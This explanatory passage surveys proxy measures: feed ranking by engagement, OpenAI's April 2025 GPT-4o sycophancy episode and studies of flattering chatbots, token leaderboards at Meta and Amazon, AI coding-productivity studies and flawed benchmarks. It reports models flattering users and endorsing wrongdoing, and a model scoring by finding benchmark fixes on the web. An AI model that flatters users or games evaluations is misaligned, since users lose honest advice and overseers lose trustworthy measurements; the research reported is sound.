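The audit's sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall. The audit also captured only a single moment, so it can't show that the feed has a lasting effect on anyone's politics. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about the other party over periods of up to three months.

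Epstein and colleagues compared feeds with users' broader values instead of their opinions of single tweets. In September and October 2024 they asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed by posts in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to express values they shared, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted had an average correlation of −0.15 with users' own, so it partly undid the match users had created by choosing whom to follow. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

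Replies may explain part of this. Users liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. A person who argues with a post they dislike would then get more posts of that kind. The researchers have not tested this explanation experimentally, and their evidence on engagement comes from only 961 actions by 149 people.

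### The case for engagement, and what platforms add to it

One can defend engagement as a measure without believing that every click is wise. Clicks cost almost nothing to collect, arrive within seconds and cover nearly every post, whereas few people answer surveys. Clicks also record people's choices about how to spend their own time.

Ranking by engagement brings people back, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over three months. They also saw 70 per cent more posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and 20 per cent more on Instagram. The normal feeds already included scores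 for quality, so the result supports ranking as those companies practised it, not ranking by engagement alone.

Staff at the workshop said that actions that take effort or show intent, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following its author, were better than other kinds of engagement at predicting whether users would keep returning. A platform can therefore improve its ranking by giving these actions more weight. But people also put effort into long, angry replies, so effort alone doesn't show that they value a post.

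Most platforms also use quality scores, which rate an item without regard to who is looking at it. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, watch time had fallen by 0.5 per cent, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality scores for a random group of users. Their activity was up by about 0.4 per cent after a month but down after two years. Platforms usually test a change for only one or two weeks before launch, so they would have misjudged both changes. Low-quality posts eventually drove people away, which gave the companies a commercial reason to add quality scores. Companies would not have the same reason if posts harmed people but still brought them back.

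Surveys measure users' stated preferences more directly than clicks do. A platform asks a random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, trains a model to predict the answer for everyone else, and adds the prediction to the ranking formula. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used these predictions when ranking political posts, which cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent.

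A predicted survey answer is itself a proxy. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4 per cent of the variation in the actual answers. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. People give nearly everything four or five out of five, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues still think the most promising next step is to use such surveys more widely and improve quality scores. Milli and colleagues likewise expect stated preferences to complement engagement data rather than replace it.

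### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI met the same problem with its chatbot, ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon found that the model flattered them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

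OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and sets the weight of each. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

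Changes that are harmless on their own can together make a model more flattering. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and each of two new signals favours the flattering answer by 0.6 points. With either new signal alone, the honest answer still leads by 0.4. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and not all of its changes were reward signals.

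Before the release, OpenAI's usual automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, estimates that the whole review produced hundreds of signals. Some of the expert testers who talk with each model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

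OpenAI launched the update despite those impressions because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see a problem with the model's behaviour. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a fuller account three days later, it described its view of the thumbs data's role as an early assessment. Both accounts come from the company, which did not release an experiment that removed only the thumbs data. That data is a plausible cause, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery it produced.

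### Whether people prefer assistants that mislead them

Chatbots can learn sycophancy without thumbs buttons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the research on it to tests by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues then found that five assistants changed factual answers to fit what users said and copied users' mistakes. People who compare answers for training data sometimes favour one that agrees with the user even when it is no more truthful, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn to favour agreement.

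The most detailed evidence on how this affects users comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was at fault in a dispute. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them.

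In two experiments with 1,605 people, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In a third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Afterwards, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people with the other chatbot did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

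The same people rated the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, according to a preprint of the research by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). Any company that trained on those ratings, or ranked models by users' votes, would reward the version that left people less willing to repair a quarrel.

The imagined disputes give the clearest evidence of worse judgement, because a crowd had already decided that the person was wrong. Nobody had checked who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also compared two kinds of reply with each other, so part of the difference may come from the critical reply making people doubt themselves. The researchers measured people's intentions rather than their actions.

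The effect on people's judgement did not depend on whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or on whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. Labelling answers as AI-generated, or making them sound colder, is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the dispute less often and included less about how that person might see it, which may explain the effect.

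Not everyone wants flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people held short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6 per cent, well above the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the rest to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging assistant more often called its advice objective. A single measure of which assistant people prefer combines choices made for these different reasons.

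### Adding a second measure that must not fall

A common response to such failures is to add a second measure that must not fall, which software companies often call a guardrail. For example, a platform might launch a change that raises clicks only if user satisfaction doesn't drop. This rules out changes that raise clicks while clearly lowering satisfaction, but it works only if the platform can detect the drop.

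The effects of ranking changes on users' satisfaction and well-being are hard to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 0.05 with a conventional statistical test, a platform needs about 6,300 survey answers from each of two groups. For a fall of 0.01 it needs about 157,000 from each. Facebook once surveyed 100,000 people about a major change and found no difference in well-being, but a survey of that size would miss a fall of 0.01 more often than not.

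A team that reads "no significant fall" as "no fall" will approve many small losses. If 20 changes each lower satisfaction by 0.01 standard deviations and the losses add up, satisfaction falls by 0.2 standard deviations, although every change passed its test. A stricter rule would require the people who want to launch a change to show that any fall is smaller than a stated limit. This would require larger trials and delay some harmless changes. Platforms can also measure the combined effect directly by withholding all of a team's new features from one group of users for 6 to 12 months and comparing that group with everyone else.

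Narrower questions work better than questions about general well-being. Workshop participants said it is possible to reduce the number of teenagers who report unwanted contact from strangers, but quite difficult to raise general well-being. When Instagram hid like counts on posts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2 per cent, but well-being did not change.

The second measure also has to avoid sharing the first one's errors. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, ratings of quality, trust and willingness to return all rose with sycophancy, so none of them would have stopped a sycophantic model. The second measure has to be independent of the user's approval, for example by using questions with known answers or disputes that outsiders have already judged. Researchers now have several tests of this kind, including SYCON Bench, which records how quickly a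 model abandons its position when a user keeps pressing.

Once developers train against such a test, it becomes a target too. A model that loses points whenever it agrees may learn to contradict users who are right, so the test needs cases where the user is right as well as cases where the user is wrong. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also distinguishes agreement from support, since an assistant can encourage someone and still criticise their plan. Training against a score that penalised all warmth would remove something that users have good reason to like.

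A company cannot design a guardrail metric, a measure that must not fall, for a fault it has not thought of. Since April 2025, OpenAI has added sycophancy tests to its release process, but it has also promised to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when user trials look good.

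## Counting AI use and output at work

Companies that buy AI tools for their own staff also need a measure of success, and the easiest numbers to collect are the furthest from the result they want. A software company pays for tokens to generate code. Colleagues accept some of that code into the product, the company releases a new version, and customers may find it useful. The bill shows token use, whereas value to customers can take months to appear and has no agreed unit. An increase at one step doesn't guarantee an increase at the next, because a developer may delete the code, reviewers may accept a change nobody needed, and customers may not use the release. Most of the evidence comes from software, where programmers' tools keep detailed records of their work.

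### Token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

In April 2026 The Information reported that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard ranking colleagues by the number of tokens they used (summarised in Munis 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). The leaderboard, called Claudeonomics after Anthropic's model Claude, covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250, with titles such as "Token Legend". In 30 days staff used more than 60 trillion tokens. The top user averaged 281 billion, which would cost over $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Some employees raised their totals by running AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) for hours, a habit known as tokenmaxxing.

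The leaderboard came down two days after the report. Meta said the employee had removed it without being asked to. A notice on the page said it was removed because its data had been shared outside Meta, and did not mention waste. The Information also reported that Meta had a separate, official dashboard of token use for software engineers. Meta had told staff the year before that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, so employees had a reason to look like heavy users even on an unofficial ranking.

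Amazon wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week and had begun tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards, according to a Financial Times report of May 2026 summarised in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Employees said that some colleagues were running needless tasks on MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents, to raise their totals. Amazon said that token figures would not count in performance reviews, but one employee told the newspaper that "managers are looking at it". The trade magazine HCAMag reports that Amazon at first let all staff see team-wide figures, then restricted them to employees and their managers.

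These accounts come from a few unnamed employees, so nobody outside Amazon knows how common the padding was. The leaderboard also encourages more waste than the weekly target, which a developer can meet with one trivial request. A ranking by tokens has no upper limit, and each person who pads their total gives rivals a reason to pad theirs.

Managers have a reasonable case for counting use while a tool is new. In *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, Roytburg (2026) quotes Gil Luria, a technology analyst, who argues that people are set in how they work and that most won't try something new without an incentive. Luria was still uneasy about Amazon's ranking, because people will use more of a resource if they are told that doing so will make them successful. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* describes heavy use as a way to get a company's whole staff looking for valuable applications. Andrew Bosworth,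 Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens but was "5x to 10x more productive", though this is one manager's estimate for one exceptional engineer. Roytburg also points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have invested heavily in the technology they are urging their staff to use.

When a workplace first adopts an AI tool, a usage count separates employees who have never opened it from those who use it every week, so a manager can offer training to those who haven't started. Once nearly everyone uses the tool, a high count may reflect harder tasks, careless instructions or padding. Someone who learns to get the same result from a shorter request drops in a ranking by usage. Over time, managers who watch such a ranking may also start to treat heavy use as productivity itself, an error known as surrogation.

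### From tokens to accepted changes

Counting the changes that colleagues accept gets closer to the goal. Programmers propose a change through a pull request, which others can review before someone merges it into the main version of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that made merged pull requests a target. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit how many AI tokens they could use. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

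In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly token spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7 over the same period, so spending on the tool per pull request rose more than tenfold. A token leaderboard would have greatly exaggerated the company's progress, even by the company's own measure.

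The doubling also includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12 per cent as soon as a developer started using AI, then gradually by about another 31 per cent with use (1.12 × 1.31 is roughly 1.46).

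Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, which makes the size of the effect uncertain. Someone may start using AI in the same month they decide to work harder, and productive people use the tools more because they produce more. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted the tools, gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. They also regard their main estimate as an upper bound for the industry, because the company had unlimited budgets, many new projects and keen managers.

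The records suggest that developers did not split their changes in two to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 per cent. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. Gaming would probably have started when the target was announced, but output barely changed then and rose only as each developer took up AI. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. None of this shows that the extra code was useful. Longer changes may just contain wordier code, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

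The target did more damage to code review. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI program rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Each merged pull request counted the same whether no person had read it or a colleague had examined it closely, so the count rose partly because acceptance required less human work.

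Short-term checks showed no collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the researchers had no data on service failures or on how hard the new code will be to maintain. Human review is also limited in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. He and colleagues advise companies that set a target for output to also set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly.

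### From written code to software that people use

He and his colleagues had no release records, so their study ends at merged changes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied every stage from lines of code to releases, the packaged versions of a program. Their data covered more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI privately.

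Demirer and colleagues estimated separate effects for autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, and for agents that write and edit code while the developer supervises. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and one pull request can contain several commits.

| Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
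| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues report that AI raised commits by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. They reach these totals by adding up the effects of successive tools, but the two totals don't cover the same tools. The total for commits includes agents that work unattended, for which they report no effect on releases. For supervised agents alone, the gap is still large, with commits up 109 per cent and releases up 20 per cent.

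These figures average each person's percentage change, so an occasional programmer counts as much as a prolific one. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55 per cent, but total commits rise by only 11 per cent. Supervised agents raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active quarter.

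People may also try a new tool just as they begin a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting rise of 23 per cent in commits. Even if Docker caused none of that rise, it is far smaller than the effect of the agents. The estimate for releases is less reliable, because most developers had made no releases beforehand and so were left out of the calculation, and because the effect was close to zero for two of the three agent products.

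Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with effort such as checking and coordination. If the incoming material grows by a factor of A while human effort stays fixed, the output of the stage grows by a factor of:

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the stage's output initially depends on incoming material, and σ is how easily more material can make up for a lack of human effort. The pattern of gains fits a σ of 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, for illustration, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent, and ten times as much raises it by about 26 per cent, which is roughly the limit. Real developers can spend some of the time they save on reviewing, which the formula ignores, so the actual limit is probably higher.

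An increase in software releases doesn't necessarily mean an increase in use. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number grew from mid-2025, sharply in two of them and hardly at all in one. Yet total use of new applications in their first three months, judged by downloads or numbers of ratings, did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share failed to reach a modest audience. The extra applications may have been poor, or people may have needed longer to discover them. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value, since a program that saves ten hospital clerks an hour a day each is very useful but adds almost nothing to a download count. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use.

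### The share of code written by AI

The share of code that AI writes does not measure how much useful work gets done. Suppose a developer used to write 100 lines a day. If AI now writes 90 of those lines and she writes 10, the share is 90 per cent and output has not changed. If she still writes 100 lines and AI adds 900, the share is the same but there are ten times as many lines. If she spends her day correcting what AI wrote, she may finish less than before, again with the same share. Estimating a productivity gain requires a comparison with what the same people would have produced without AI.

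By the end of He and colleagues' study, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship, while the estimated gain in output was 46 per cent. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated, in *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) in the United States. The resulting rise in developers' quarterly output was only 3.6 per cent, according to the summary published with their data. They counted code contributions as output, so even the 3.6 per cent figure does not measure value.

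The share is also hard to measure. In He and colleagues' main analysis, 36 of the 113 developers with no AI use in their tool logs had opened at least one pull request with the AI label.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Asking developers whether AI makes them faster is an alternative to counting code, but their answers can be wrong. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that the developers nevertheless thought AI had sped them up. It also cites earlier studies in which developers liked AI autocomplete although it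 had little or no measurable effect. One possible reason is that work seems to go faster when it takes less effort.

The 19 per cent slowdown applies to the tools and tasks of early 2025. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had kept tasks out of the trial if they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, where he thought AI might have helped more. The trial may therefore have missed some of the work that benefited most from AI, even in early 2025.

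METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, including agents. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 per cent less for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones. Both intervals include zero change, so neither result alone establishes that AI saved time.

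METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

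A trial can miss a large effect if developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If she submits only the second five, the trial will find no effect, even though random assignment worked perfectly. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

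Even the time spent on a task has become harder to define. Some developers told METR that they worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to say how long either task took. Others said that the quality of the code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had used AI.

METR has since turned to surveys as one source of evidence, while warning that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In its May 2026 survey, METR asks separately how much AI increased people's speed and how much it increased the value of what they produced. The two answers can differ widely because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a developer uses an agent to build a small charting tool in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. She is ten times as fast on that task. But without AI she would have skipped the tool and spent the hour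 on other work, so the gain is only the tool's value minus the value of that work.

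## Benchmark scores and leaderboards for AI models

Benchmarks avoid the main problem with METR's trials, because the tasks are fixed in advance and participants can't hold back tasks they would rather not do. A program usually marks the answers, so anyone can easily compare two AI models. But developers announce new models with their benchmark scores, which makes each score a target, and several choices that go into a score can raise it without improving the model.

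### How a score is made

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, has 500 tasks. Each is a fault report that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report, the code from before the repair, and a prompt containing written instructions. It works inside a harness, the software that gives it the task, runs its commands and determines what it can remember. When the model submits a change, a program runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set should pass only if the change repairs the fault, and the other checks that the rest of the code still works. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

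Each step leaves room to raise the score. A developer can train the model on the tasks or on close copies of them, write a prompt that hints at what the tests check, or build a harness that does part of the work. Incomplete repairs can pass loose tests. A developer can also give the model four independent attempts at each task and count any success, so that a task the model solves half the time counts as solved 94 per cent of the time. Some of these changes also help customers, who may get the same harness or be able to make several attempts themselves, but the score misleads customers who don't get the same help.

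### Faulty tests and leaked answers

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tests were to blame for the remaining failures. The company had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks.

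The 59.4 per cent figure represents about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. It doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, which OpenAI did not audit. Tests that o3 passed reliably are unlikely to reject correct answers, though they could accept wrong ones. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of all the tasks were flawed.

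In one faulty task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description did not include that name, so correct repairs that used a different name failed. In another, the tests covered three separate bugs, but the description covered only one. Such flaws lower the scores of models that have never seen the answers. If all 82 tasks were impossible without having seen the answers, such a model could score at most 84 per cent.

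Some of the benchmark's answers were in the models' training data, which includes public code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. Each could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks. These results show that answers had leaked, but they do not measure how much the leak raised scores.

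OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the advice after auditing that benchmark too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). In a separate review, engineers working five to a task judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). Neither review covered the tasks the filter had passed, so the true number may be higher.

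Some of these faults raise scores, such as "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose this fault most often for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while the agents put the figure at 4.1 per cent. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge, because it sells models that compete on these benchmarks. But it published examples from Verified that others can check, and the second audit contradicted OpenAI's own advice.

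A model can also look up answers during a test. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports a study by Cursor, which makes a programming tool. In 63 per cent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved, it had found the fix on the web or in the project's history. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Looked-up answers had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking access to them lowered it by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks unaided. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped the benchmark over copied answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

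### Code that passes tests but that maintainers would reject

Even a sound test checks only whether code works, but the people who maintain a project also have to read the code and work with it for years. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for how strict and inconsistent human reviewers are.

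To make that allowance, METR had the same maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34 per cent of its changes approved would thus score 50 per cent. On average, the models' benchmark scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted approval rates and 35 points higher than the unadjusted ones. Some rejected changes were merely untidy or broke the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the fault or damaged other code.

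METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise a change after review, and better instructions might have solved many of the style problems. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025. Still, the result means that a score of 60 per cent does not show that a model would resolve 60 per cent of a real project's faults.

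### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena replaces automatic tests with votes. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. The operators, LMArena, convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates the strength of each competitor from who beat whom. On the usual scale, a model that scores d points more than its opponent should win with this probability:

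1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 52 per cent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Arena contests and found that companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also enters models in the Arena.

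Publishing only the best of several scores rewards luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on LMArena's leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher score still benefits from the noise.

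Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena about how large the benefit is. They report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions in a simulation, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from testing 10. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side allows to vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25. LMArena's 11 points therefore imply a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible for voting noise alone. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies about 27, which would require real differences between the versions. The operators make a similar point in the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* and argue that helping a company find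 its best version is part of a benchmark's job.

LMArena is right that fresh votes remove luck, but a version that voters really do like more will still score higher, and it may not be the most useful. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such rankings reflect how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. The more versions a company tries, the more strongly it selects for that appeal, much as training on users' ratings can select for flattery. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that LMArena's first public reply ignored the incentive to enter dozens of versions and hide all but the best.

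Companies whose models appear often in Arena also collect more of the voters' questions, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that an AI program judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6 per cent between the ArenaHard ranking and the ranking from human votes, but that doesn't guarantee that training a model to rise in one will raise it equally in the other.

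The researchers want the Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The new votes would help correct a score that was high by luck, but companies could still choose the version that most appeals to voters.

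### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the organisation behind the benchmark gave the model two scores on the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

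According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score came from its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The two scores also came from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter. It still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter when reasoning was set to "none", so the harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning.

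OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

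Both of Astra's scores are valid. The score with the adapter is probably the better guide to what a customer would get, because OpenAI's products also keep the model's reasoning, much as people who play the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The score on the Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model works under the same conditions.

Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 per cent with 7.8 per cent, an eightfold improvement. Evaluators can help readers avoid this error by publishing their set-up, as CAIS does for harness and hardware in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench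 Pro*.

### Three results from one set of attempts

METR also measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, judged by how long a person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that this is different from how long a model can keep running. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. For a strong model, the crossing point depends heavily on the few longest tasks.

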